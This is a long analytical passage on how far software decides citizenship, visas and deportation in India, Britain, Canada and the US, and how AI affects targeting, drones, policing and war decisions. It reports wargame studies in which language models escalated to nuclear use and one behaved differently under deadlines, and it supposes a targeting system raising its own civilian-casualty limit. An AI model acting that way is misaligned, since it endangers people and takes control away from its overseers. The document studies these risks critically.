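One reason to require a human author is that somebody must answer for the harm. Critics can reply that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon is responsible for it, just as a commander who orders a minefield laid is. A law could name an officer to answer for each death, which would give the victim's family somebody to sue. But it seems unfair to punish an officer for something the machine learned to do that nobody could have predicted.

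A second reason is that a human being can understand what it means to take a life, and may hesitate. Yet soldiers already use weapons such as artillery, whose gunners may never see the people they kill. Civilians in a war zone also have a more urgent interest in staying alive than in whether whoever kills them understands what that means. If soldiers killed 50 civilians in an operation and autonomous weapons would have killed ten, insisting on human soldiers would have led to 40 more deaths. Someone who holds that a machine must never decide to kill has to accept those deaths, or doubt that the machines would ever do so well. Leo XIV relies partly on such doubt, since he prefers a reliable system to an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. This part of his argument would weaken if the machines became reliable.

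The case for requiring a human decision-maker also differs between arrest, punishment and killing. If a machine arrests the wrong man, a judge can release him within hours and order compensation. Punishment partly expresses the community's condemnation. Software can calculate a term of years, but unless a human court adopts the result as its own, it is hard to see who is condemning the prisoner. An appeal can at least cut the sentence short.

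The usual safeguard when delegating is to correct the delegate afterwards, but revoking a machine's authority to kill does not help anyone it has already killed. This is a strong reason to require a human decision before each killing wherever there is time for one. It is a much weaker reason to require one for a system that shoots down incoming missiles, which may have only seconds to act and does not aim at people.

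## Deciding who belongs: how much software decides today

A government can reinstate a citizen it struck off its register by mistake, whereas it cannot undo a killing by a machine, but mistakes about membership still do great harm because so much else depends on it. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that membership is the primary good people distribute to one another. He wrote that what we do about membership "structures all our other distributive choices" (quoted in *Spheres of Justice 4*, 2019), because it determines whom we make those choices with, who has to obey and pay taxes, and who receives goods and services. A woman whom officials wrongly refuse a pension loses money, but if they wrongly decide that she is a foreigner, she may also lose her vote and the right to stay in her home.

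Walzer argues that communities may choose most of their members, but that a state must offer citizenship to anyone it allows to settle and work under its laws. Ancient Athens denied citizenship to its metics, or resident foreigners, and he calls this kind of exclusion tyranny.

Walzer also thought that closed national borders keep neighbourhoods open. Pomona College's *Who Is a Member?* summarises his argument that, without closed borders, people would cluster with others like themselves and exclude outsiders. Samuel Hammond's forecast of company towns with checkpoints is close to what he expected if states stopped controlling entry.

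### Making the rule, applying it and enforcing it

Deciding who belongs takes three separate acts. A legislature makes a rule, for example that a citizen's child is a citizen. An official applies the rule to a person by checking her parents' papers. Border guards, airlines and employers then enforce the result.

The legislature that makes a rule normally has the final say, because it can rewrite the rule and reverse decisions officials made under it. But this does little to help one person whose entry in a register is wrong. If no court or senior official will review her case, whoever applied the rule has the final say over her. Even if a court rules for her, guards can defeat the ruling by continuing to follow the old register.

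In India, Britain, Canada and the United States, politicians still make the rules, and software helps officials apply and enforce them. How much the software decides depends on who can overrule it and whether they do.

### Family trees in Assam

People in Assam, a state in north-east India near Bangladesh, have argued about illegal migration for decades. Under the Supreme Court's supervision, state officials updated the National Register of Citizens. Applicants had to trace their family back to documents from before midnight on 24 March 1971.

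*National Register Of Citizens In Assam* (Informatics, 2016), by Prateek Hajela, the official in charge, describes how software checked these claims. Workers digitised about 20 million entries from a 1951 register and old electoral rolls, and gave each a code. According to The Hindu's *National Register of Citizens update, or a dance of data*, about 95% of Assam's population used these records in their applications. Hajela worried that impostors would "adopt" somebody else's ancestor, so the software listed everyone who had cited the same code and compared the list with the family trees applicants had declared. If two strangers claimed the same grandfather, their trees would not match.

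A local official then read a computer-generated report on each applicant and made a recommendation, and a district official took the final decision.

*Assam's National Register of Citizenship* (Ranjan, 2018) reports that the draft register of 30 July 2018 included 28.9 million of about 32.9 million applicants. People could then file claims and objections. The final list of August 2019 included 31.1 million people and left out about 1.9 million, according to Al Jazeera's *India excludes nearly 2 million people from Assam citizen list*. Officials had therefore changed the result for at least half of the four million people missing from the draft. Some of those changes corrected clerks' mistakes rather than the software's.

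Many of the remaining decisions look arbitrary. Siddique and Ramachandran (2024) describe how officials accepted one of Jainul Biwi's children but left her and her other children off the list.

Officials in Assam could overrule the software, and often did, but the 1.9 million people left out have not been able to appeal the officials' decisions. They need a rejection slip before they can go to one of the state's foreigners' tribunals, and Hindustan Times' *Yet to begin issuing rejection slips to 1.9 million left out* (2026) reported on 3 October that the central government had not begun to issue the slips. If all of them appealed, each of Assam's roughly 100 tribunals would get about 19,000 cases. At ten cases a day, 250 days a year, hearing them would take nearly eight years.

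People on the list have not gained much either. According to a petition described in July in Roy's *NRC Assam*, the government has issued them no identity cards. On 17 November the Supreme Court agreed to consider the All Assam Students' Union's request to re-examine the register. The union thinks that 1.9 million exclusions are too few. Assam's government also wants a complete revision, while the opposition Congress party wants the list implemented, according to the Sentinel's *Supreme Court Admits AASU's Plea for Error-Free NRC*. The court and the central government have the final say, but after seven years neither has settled whether these people are citizens.

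### Red and green visas in Britain

Governments have automated visa decisions further than citizenship decisions, though a visa is only a first step towards membership. According to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020), software at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had rated every entry visa application red, amber or green since at least 2015. Officers were supposed to use the rating only to decide how closely to examine an application.

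About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). An officer who wanted to approve a red application had to justify the decision to a senior colleague. In 2017 the government's borders inspector said the software had become a "de facto decision-making tool".

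The gap in success rates does not prove that, because a good tool would also give more red ratings to weak applications, and officers approved nearly half of the red ones. The way the Home Office fed results back into the software is more worrying. Applicants from certain countries automatically got a red rating, and a country could be added to that group for having many "adverse events", which included refused visas.

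Suppose two countries each send 1,000 equally good applications, and the software rates all of the first country's red and all of the second's green. If the ratings sway officers enough that red and green applications succeed at their usual rates, officers will refuse about 514 people from the first country and five from the second. The next year's figures will then make applicants from the first country look like a risk.

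The charity Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal group Foxglove challenged the software in court. The Home Office denied that the software discriminated, but stopped using it from 7 August 2020, before a judge could rule. According to Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*, the home secretary also promised a full review.

### What British officials use now

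The Home Office has since put software into much more of the immigration system. In *Automated Discrimination*, Chiusi (2026) lists tools on trial or in use that estimate asylum seekers' ages, search migrants' phones and rate possible sham marriages red or green.

Another of these tools, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), suggests which case an enforcement official should act on next. The data regulator, the ICO, accepted in its *Decision notice* (2024) that IPIC only makes recommendations and that a caseworker always makes the final decision. The Home Office says it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations. However, Privacy International, a campaign group that studied the training materials, found that officials must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. As with the old rule about red visas, a busy official can save time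 by agreeing with the software. Privacy International took its objections to the ICO in August 2025.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that the Home Office uses two tools built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in every asylum decision. One has searched country information for all asylum decision-makers since July 2025, and the other has summarised interviews for all caseworkers since April 2026. In the pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) reports that after the national launch, 45 of the 203 summaries that the Home Office checked failed, or about 22%. The Home Office's experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries written between April and July.

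Applicants may correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary that the decision-maker reads. She can overrule the summary only if she suspects an error, and to confirm it she has to read the transcript, which the tool was supposed to save her from doing. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but that would also give her less reason to check for them.

Refused asylum seekers can generally still appeal to a tribunal. ICIBI's *An inspection of administrative reviews* describes how a 2014 law removed that right for various other immigration decisions. In those cases, many applicants can now only ask the Home Office to review its own decision.

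### Canada's one-way rule

Canada uses software to approve part of some visitor visa applications, but the software never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal, according to *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), from the immigration department, IRCC. IRCC began sorting online applications from China and India with the software in 2018. In January 2022 it added a model for all other countries, according to its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*. The models automatically approve the eligibility part of simple applications. An officer then checks whether anything else, such as a criminal record, bars the person from entering, and makes the final decision.

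The department still relies on this arrangement and is expanding it. Immigration News Canada reported that a November 2025 government assessment described a similar model for students who want to extend their permits.

The software comes close to having the final say on eligibility when it approves an application, because the officer who then receives it is there to check other things. Officers still decide eligibility when the software does not approve it. This division of work is sensible if a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful approval. It does not entirely remove the British problem, because groups of applicants whom the software rarely approves will face more human scrutiny, and so more chances of refusal.

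### Finding people to deport from the United States

American agencies have used software mainly to find people. In spring 2025, immigration officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a national police database and got some 6,400 matches. An official told a federal court that 10 to 20 employees had done the work. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) then terminated the records of thousands of students. Some had committed only a traffic violation, and others had faced charges that prosecutors dropped.

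Students filed more than 100 lawsuits, and judges issued about 50 orders in their favour. On 25 April the government said it would restore the records. The software only matched names, which clerks could have done more slowly. But the few employees involved could hardly have examined thousands of matches carefully in a few weeks, so judges were the first people to look closely at many of the cases. ICE soon adopted a new policy that lets it end a student's record when the State Department revokes the visa.

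Courts have less power over the visas themselves. American law generally bars them from reviewing a revocation unless it is the only ground for deporting the person. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to search students' social media for apparent support for Hamas. That summer, in a trial about the arrests of pro-Palestinian students and academics, officials testified that analysts compiled reports by hand, so it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. The judge ruled in September that the government had unlawfully targeted people for their speech.

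ICE has also bought tools to help choose whom to pursue. In April 2025 it agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, which is meant to help the agency decide whom to deport first. The contract is due to run until September 2027. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool that maps possible targets and scores how likely each one is to live at a given address, though agents still choose which addresses to visit.

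ICE agents rely more directly on Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face with government photographs. Congressman Bennie Thompson said in October 2025 that ICE had told his committee it treats a match as "definitive", and that an agent may ignore a birth certificate if the app identifies the person as a foreigner. It is unclear how often agents disregard a match. If Thompson's account is right, a match can override the usual proof of citizenship during an arrest, and the app comes closer to determining the outcome than any of the British or Canadian tools. A judge can still free the person, but only after ICE has detained them.

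### Membership without territory

All these systems guard a territory, but some kinds of membership don't require one. Since 2014, Estonia has offered e-residency, which gives foreigners, for a fee, a digital identity card for signing documents and running an Estonian company from abroad. Well over 100,000 people have signed up. E-residents are more like customers of the Estonian state than members of it, because the card does not let them live in Estonia, vote in its elections or cross a border. Estonia chooses who may have one, and in 2022 it stopped taking applications from Russian and Belarusian citizens.

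Online communities that call themselves states can grant even less. Asgardia, which the businessman Igor Ashurbeyli founded in 2016, has a constitution, a parliament and a small satellite that carried its members' files into orbit. No government recognises it, and its members still depend on the countries where they live for police, courts and passports. Members of the network states that Balaji Srinivasan proposes would too, unless existing governments recognised those states.

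A passport works because the state that issues it promises to take the holder back, so other countries can let him in knowing they can send him back. Asgardia cannot make this promise because it has no land where its members could live. Formal recognition helps, but the promise matters more. Only about a dozen states recognise Taiwan diplomatically, yet most of the world accepts Taiwanese passports because Taiwan controls an island and readmits its people.

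India has the opposite difficulty in Assam. Like any state, it has the final say over who its own members are, but it cannot make anyone a member of another state. According to Ranjan, Bangladesh has repeatedly maintained that none of its citizens are living in India illegally. If no other country accepts the people India declares are not Indian, India may be unable to deport them, and they could end up stateless.

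Tuvalu, a Pacific island country, is trying to remain a state even if the sea covers its land. In a treaty in force since 2024, Australia and Tuvalu agreed that Tuvalu's statehood will continue despite rising seas, and that up to 280 Tuvaluans a year can move to Australia. Tuvalu can put its records and ceremonies online, but if the land is lost, its people will still need another state to give them somewhere to live.

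An AI-run institution that took over a state from within would inherit the state's international recognition, so its citizens' passports would still work. If an AI instead ruled openly in its own name, other governments might refuse its documents even if it fully controlled its territory, and its subjects would then have trouble leaving.

### Could AI systems be members?

At an investment conference in October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced that it had made Sophia, a talking robot, a citizen. The announcement was mostly publicity, but Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think that some digital minds might be sentient or have some other basis for claiming moral or political status. They also think that human rules would not always suit such minds.

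Walzer's argument about metics offers some support for admitting AI systems as members, since they already do a lot of work under laws they have no say in. But Walzer objected that citizens could govern metics without regard for their interests, and nobody yet knows how to establish whether an AI has interests. If it does, membership need not include a vote at first. Children are citizens, and the law protects them from cruelty long before they can vote.

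Voting is harder to extend to AI systems because software is easy to copy. Suppose a country has 10 million human voters and gives AI systems full citizenship. An owner who makes 20 million AI citizens and trains them all to vote his way has two-thirds of the votes. That is enough to win even if every human votes against him, and in many countries it is enough to change the constitution. He would usually need far fewer. If the human vote splits 52% to 48%, the margin is 400,000 votes, so 400,001 copies can reverse the result.

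Something similar has happened with companies, which are also cheap to create. Newark, Delaware, let companies that owned property vote in a 2018 referendum, and one man voted 31 times on behalf of different companies. The city later stopped companies from voting.

Making AI citizens wait 18 years to vote, as human children do, would delay the owner's majority but not prevent it. If all copies of a model shared one vote, the owner could alter each copy slightly and call it a new model. The law could forbid owners to tell AI citizens how to vote, but the AIs' training might already have determined their votes.

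A legislature could instead reserve, say, 10% of the votes for AI citizens, however many there were. Human voters would keep their majority. But whoever made the most copies would control the reserved votes, which would be enough to decide a close election.

### Forethought's fixed votes

Forethought proposes fixed voting shares for countries, rather than for AI citizens, in a coalition of democracies that would run the first AGI project. Each country's share would reflect its size at the start. Under one person, one vote, the country whose population grew fastest could take over the project, either by multiplying digital citizens or by using artificial wombs and robots to raise children. Giving every country one vote would prevent this, but about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

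The drawback is that the votes may end up badly out of proportion. Suppose two countries start with votes that match their populations, and the second then adds 2.9 billion digital citizens:

| | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens at the start | 300 million | 100 million |
| Fixed votes | 60 | 20 |
| Citizens per vote at the start | 5 million | 5 million |
| Citizens later | 300 million | 3 billion |
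| Citizens per vote later | 5 million | 150 million |

Under one person, one vote, Country B would now have 91% of the votes. Under the fixed system it has 25%, and each of its citizens has a thirtieth of the influence of a citizen of Country A. The system is meant to limit the influence of mindless copies of one program, but if the new citizens are people in every sense that matters, this result is a serious injustice.

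Britain had a version of this problem before 1832. Old Sarum, a nearly deserted hill with a handful of voters, elected two members of parliament, while the growing city of Manchester had none. Parliament changed this only after riots, partly because the members who would lose their seats had to vote on it. Forethought is tentative about its proposal and would have the coalition renegotiate its rules after some years, but countries with too many votes would have the same reason to resist a change.

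Fixed national votes also don't protect people inside each country. The owner of the 20 million AI citizens could still win every election at home and then cast his country's votes in the coalition.

### Signs that a machine decides who belongs

Software would have final control over membership if its entries stayed in force after people with legal authority had tried to change them. A court might declare a man a citizen while airport gates and banks kept rejecting him because the register still listed him as a foreigner. Parliament might widen the rule for citizenship, but the register might still apply the old rule years later because nobody could safely change the software.

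An earlier warning sign would be the loss of other evidence of citizenship. In Assam, people could challenge a decision with old electoral rolls, land records and school certificates. If a digital register became the only proof of citizenship, a woman missing from it would have no evidence to show a judge, who would have no reason to doubt the register. An official rule that a face match outranks a birth certificate is a step in that direction.

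A government could test its control of the citizen register by deleting a volunteer's entry without warning the staff who run it. A judge would then order them to restore the entry, and the government would count the days until a border gate, a bank and a hospital accepted her as a citizen again. If that took a week, the judge would still be in charge, but if engineers could restore her only by getting the system to classify her as eligible, the software would already have the final say.

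## Authorising force: how much machines decide today

In most official uses of force, software finds people or steers weapons, while the law leaves the decision to a human. An immigration agent who trusts a face-matching app over a birth certificate still makes the arrest himself, and a judge can still free the person. How much the human really decides varies greatly from case to case.

### From the cabinet to the trigger

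An air strike depends on at least four decisions. A government goes to war, commanders set rules for using force, somebody chooses a target, and a person or a machine carries out the attack. Police work involves the same decisions except the first.

| Decision | Who may legally make it | What AI does now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Going to war | Heads of government, in some countries only with parliament's consent | Sorts intelligence and forecasts attacks |
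| Setting the rules for using force | Ministers, commanders, police chiefs and legislatures | Little that the public knows of, though a threshold in software can work as a rule |
| Choosing a target | Military commanders, or police officers and judges for arrests | Suggests people and places to attack, and matches faces |
| Carrying out the strike or arrest | Soldiers and police officers | Steers some drones to their targets and fires some defensive weapons |

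Each level limits the ones below it. If the rules put power stations off limits, an intelligence officer may not pick one as a target. A state could therefore let machines fire every shot and still have the final say over force, as long as people decided when its army fought and could change the rules. So far, machines have the largest role at the two lower levels.

### Lavender and the choice of targets

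The best-known case of software choosing human targets comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972, an Israeli magazine, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. His account relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

According to a summary by Fortune (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 by how many of a militant's characteristics they matched. The data behind the scores also included some civil defence workers. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. Ynetnews reported that, according to the officers, an intelligence unit had checked a random sample, concluded that Lavender was right 90% of the time, and got approval to use it widely.

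Officers could then adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One source, whom Longreads (2024) quotes, usually spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure it was a man. At that speed, a single officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If one name in ten was wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who were not militants. Checking for men would have caught a woman who had borrowed a militant's phone, but not a male ambulance driver who behaved like a militant in the data. (The army did not attack everyone on the list, so these figures cannot show how many people it killed by mistake.)

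The Israeli army, or IDF, rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. It said it had no AI system for identifying terrorists or predicting who was one, and that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. Its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and assess the likely harm to civilians.

The army and the officers contradict each other about what the software did. They conflict less over the checks, because the army was describing its rules, while the officers were describing what they did when superiors kept demanding more targets. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that outsiders cannot settle the matter without full access to the army's systems, but finds that the evidence points to a concern with speed more than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools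 that the army used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

Even if the officers were right about everything, people made the most important decisions. Commanders accepted an error rate of one in ten and let their staff adopt the list. Somebody also had to choose the score at which a person became a target. If 37,000 people scored above 80 and 50,000 above 70, an officer who lowered the threshold from 80 to 70 would add 13,000 people without looking at any of them. Choosing the threshold may look like a technical matter, but it sets a rule for using force. On this account, the software chose the individuals, while people still controlled the rules for choosing them. The Israeli state kept all its authority over force, but the people on the list were no longer protected by having somebody consider their case.

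### Drones that finish the attack without a pilot

In Ukraine, machines have taken over part of the attack, largely because of jamming. Both armies disrupt the radio link between drones and their pilots, and a drone that loses its pilot in the last few hundred metres usually misses. Engineers have responded with software that locks onto a target the pilot has picked and flies the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that such software raised the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the software cuts the number of drones needed per hit from nearly seven to about 1.3, an advantage that no army short of drones and pilots would willingly give up.

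Here the pilot still chooses whom to attack. The next step is a drone that looks for targets by itself, and Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian model called the V2U could do this. How often such drones choose their own targets is hard to establish, because investigators can identify a drone's computer from its wreckage but can seldom tell who picked the target. The newest public assessment is in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report from 21 November. Activists told the agency that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few instances, but that no army had deployed them widely. The claim about limited deployment is more believable because these activists want a ban and have reason to stress how far the weapons have spread.

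No sharp line separates the two kinds of drone. A pilot can mark one tank, or he can mark an area on a map and set the drone to attack any tank it finds there. If the area is a single field and the drone has ten minutes, he knows roughly what he is authorising. If it is a whole district and the drone has all day, a tank crew may surrender or a farmer may drive a tractor through, and the drone will have to determine whether they are valid targets. The pilot authorises the attack in both cases, but in the second he hardly chooses the target.

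### Armed robots and the police

In July 2016, police in Dallas attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman who had killed five officers. Officers steered the robot and detonated the explosives, so the robot made no decisions. There is no well-documented case of a police robot choosing for itself whom to harm.

In the United States, states and cities have written most of the rules for such machines. California made police forces get approval from elected officials for military equipment, so San Francisco's Board of Supervisors had to decide in November 2022 whether police could kill with remote-controlled robots. The supervisors voted eight to three to allow it as a last resort, but reversed the decision a week later after protests. North Dakota has banned lethal weapons on police drones since 2015, but not less lethal ones such as tear gas.

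Companies have set some limits too. In 2022 Axon, which makes the Taser, proposed putting Tasers on drones in schools, but paused the plan after most of its ethics board resigned. The same year, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers promised not to arm their general-purpose robots. Unlike San Francisco's vote, which binds the city's police until elected officials change it, such a promise does not bind new manufacturers.

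Software has more influence over whom police arrest. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches after a program wrongly matched his driving licence photograph with a shop's security video. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed to stop arresting people based on a face match alone. If Congressman Bennie Thompson's account of the app Mobile Fortify is right, immigration agents follow nearly the opposite rule. Both agencies use much the same technology, and people decided how much weight to give it.

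### AI advice on going to war

Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics at the Australian National University, leads a research project on how AI affects the decision to go to war. Her work with the sociologist Jenny Davis focuses on governments whose leaders still make that decision. They expect AI to advise officials at many stages of the process and eventually become difficult to leave out.

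Some of this advice already exists. Between 2019 and 2021 an American intelligence unit trained a system called Raven Sentry to predict insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, reportedly with 70% accuracy. The consultancy Rhombus Power says its models predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine four months ahead. Such forecasts matter legally because international law lets states use force in self-defence, and some governments claim the right to strike before an attack they expect.

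A forecast can seem much more certain than it is. Suppose a system warns of 90% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 5% of the months when no attack is coming. If an attack is coming in only one month out of 200, about one warning in 12 will be right. A cabinet told only that the system catches 90% of attacks could easily start a war over a false alarm.

Erskine has described how such advice could weaken restraint, since leaders might feel less responsible for a war that a machine recommended, and the machine might make a doubtful judgement look settled. She and Davis add that a state could lose its ability to learn. States respect limits on war partly because they can review what they did, take criticism and change their procedures. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, for example, a British inquiry found that the government had gone to war before exhausting peaceful alternatives,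 and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. Officials then revised how ministers receive and challenge advice on national security.

Erskine and Davis think AI would hinder this kind of learning in four ways. It would reroute advice, making it less clear who is responsible for it. Investigators often could not tell why a model reached its conclusion. Officials would get used to trusting the output, and their procedures might allow less and less time to check it. Because models learn from past data, they would favour what states have done before.

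So far this is a theory, which Erskine and Davis present as a starting point for research. They accept that AI could also help a state judge whether force is lawful. The worry about hidden reasons is serious, since the Iraq inquiry could question ministers about what they had believed. But if the government had kept the model and its data, investigators could remove one intelligence report, rerun the forecast and see whether the answer changed, which they could not do with a cabinet. The claim about favouring the past fits statistical systems such as Raven Sentry better than the language models of 2026, which can reason about a situation with no close precedent.

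The argument about procedures seems the strongest, because it would still hold if the technology changed. If a model gave good warnings for five years, a ministry would struggle to justify paying a second team of analysts to check them.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have had language models play national leaders to find out what advice the models might give. In a well-known 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of eight invented countries. According to the summary by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), most of the models escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Rivera's models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

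Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, used newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move, then simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action. The action could differ from the announcement, so models could bluff. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

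In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are for attacking armies on the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options involving concession or surrender, even when losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a smaller nuclear step that the simulation's random accidents then escalated.

GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four of its matches against the other models. When a deadline was approaching, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight matches. A defence ministry that had tested it only in crises without a deadline would have thought it safe.

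The 95% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game. In some scenarios, the attacking side was also told that its opportunity might not come again. A player trying to win had good reason to go further than its opponent, and no real people were at risk. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that included them.

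Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, put real countries in them, and asked eight models each question five times, which gave them about 380,000 answers. Half of the scenarios were about how far to escalate in a crisis. In these, the share of answers in favour of a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of those were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share of answers in favour of actual use, at 1.9%, but also the highest share in favour of not escalating at all.

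These results are closer to Payne's than they look. His games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions in each. If each decision independently carried a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, at least one side would use nuclear weapons in 45% of games, and with a 10% chance, in 96%. An adviser has many opportunities to recommend a nuclear strike during a crisis, and a leader has to reject every such recommendation to avoid nuclear use.

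The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, so a minister who asked a model the same question twice might have got different advice. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Neither study can show how a human leader would treat such advice, which matters more than the advice itself as long as leaders make the decisions.

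### The rules in December 2026

American policy on autonomous weapons is set out in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in urgent cases. Because the directive is the department's own policy, its leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress. Lethal autonomous warfare could therefore already fall under the "all lawful uses" that Hegseth demanded from Anthropic.

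The rule for nuclear weapons is simpler but has no legal force. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states that have said something similar, all except Israel and North Korea. Inspectors can count missiles, but it is hard to see how they could check whether a human or a machine would decide to launch them.

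In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that an American nuclear strike would kill them before they could respond, and engineers considered a system that would retaliate automatically. Despite that fear, the leadership preferred to leave the final decision to people, and the version that entered service, called Perimeter, passed the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker.

Promises of human control cover the decision to launch but little of what comes before it. If an AI system interpreted the satellite data, estimated the enemy's intentions and drew up the options, a president with six minutes to choose would know little beyond the system's output. Under the 2024 statement, he would still be in control.

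No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war apply to them. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. A week of talks in Geneva ended on 21 November without one. The talks took place under a convention on conventional weapons with 128 member states, any of which can block a decision.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, and an hour and a half later both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument"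 and left its legal status open. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News gives a similar account of the outcome.

Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to look elsewhere. A group of states did this with landmines in 1997, writing their own treaty after talks under the same convention had disappointed them. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise bind mainly the states that feel safe.

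### When approval becomes a formality

Nearly all these rules assume that human approval is a real check on the machine. Approval is a formality if the reviewer would have approved almost anything the machine proposed. Outsiders cannot observe this directly, but they can get some idea from how long reviewers take, how many cases they handle and how often they say no.

The time spent checking a target is informative only when compared with the time needed to find a mistake. Suppose that a proper check of one Lavender target, including the raw intelligence, takes half an hour. Checking 37,000 people would then take 18,500 hours, or about a year's work for ten officers. A large army can spare ten officers. If Abraham's sources are right, the army gave up careful checks because it wanted targets faster than such checks could supply them.

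The refusal rate needs a comparison too. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong:

| | Targets refused | Mistakes caught | Mistakes missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers who approve almost everything | 10 | at most 10 | at least 90 |
| Reviewers who refuse at random | 100 | about 10 | about 90 |
| Reviewers who examine the evidence | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Reviewers who refuse 1% of targets when 10% are wrong must miss at least nine mistakes in ten. But the second and third groups have the same refusal rate, and only the third is doing its job. To tell them apart, an army could have a separate team examine a random sample of approved and refused targets in depth. The unit that tested Lavender reportedly took such a sample before the system was widely used. If it had kept sampling afterwards, it would have learned whether the 20-second checks achieved anything.

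People reviewing a machine's judgment need information from another source. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide, but he judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. An American Patriot crew also had the authority to disagree with its system, but had weaker grounds for doing so in March 2003, when the system classified a returning British Tornado as an enemy missile. The crew fired, killing both airmen aboard.

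When a ship's guns have only seconds to stop incoming missiles, the captain makes the important decision earlier, when he switches them to automatic. His approval is meaningful if he knows what else is in the sky and can switch them back.

By these standards, the Ukrainian pilot who marks a tank makes a real decision, and so does a Detroit detective who must find other evidence before an arrest. The officers who spent 20 seconds checking each of Lavender's targets did not make real decisions, if the accounts of their work are accurate.

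### Signs that authority has moved

Commanders keep the final say even when an army reduces approval to a formality, because they can slow the process down again whenever they like. Authority in Weber's sense would pass to a machine only if people obeyed its output as a command. An officer who bombs a house on Lavender's list is obeying the commander who told him to use the list. An army would be treating the software as an officer's superior if it punished him for rejecting a target that only the software had chosen, when no human superior had ordered the strike or the use of the list.

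Another sign would be a machine that sets its own rules. Commanders decide how many civilian deaths they will accept in an attack on a given target. A system might raise that limit after learning that stricter ones let too many enemies escape. If officers noticed and restored the old limit, they would have repaired a fault. But if they kept the new one because the system's judgment seemed better than their own, the machine would be deciding whom the army may kill rather than only choosing targets.

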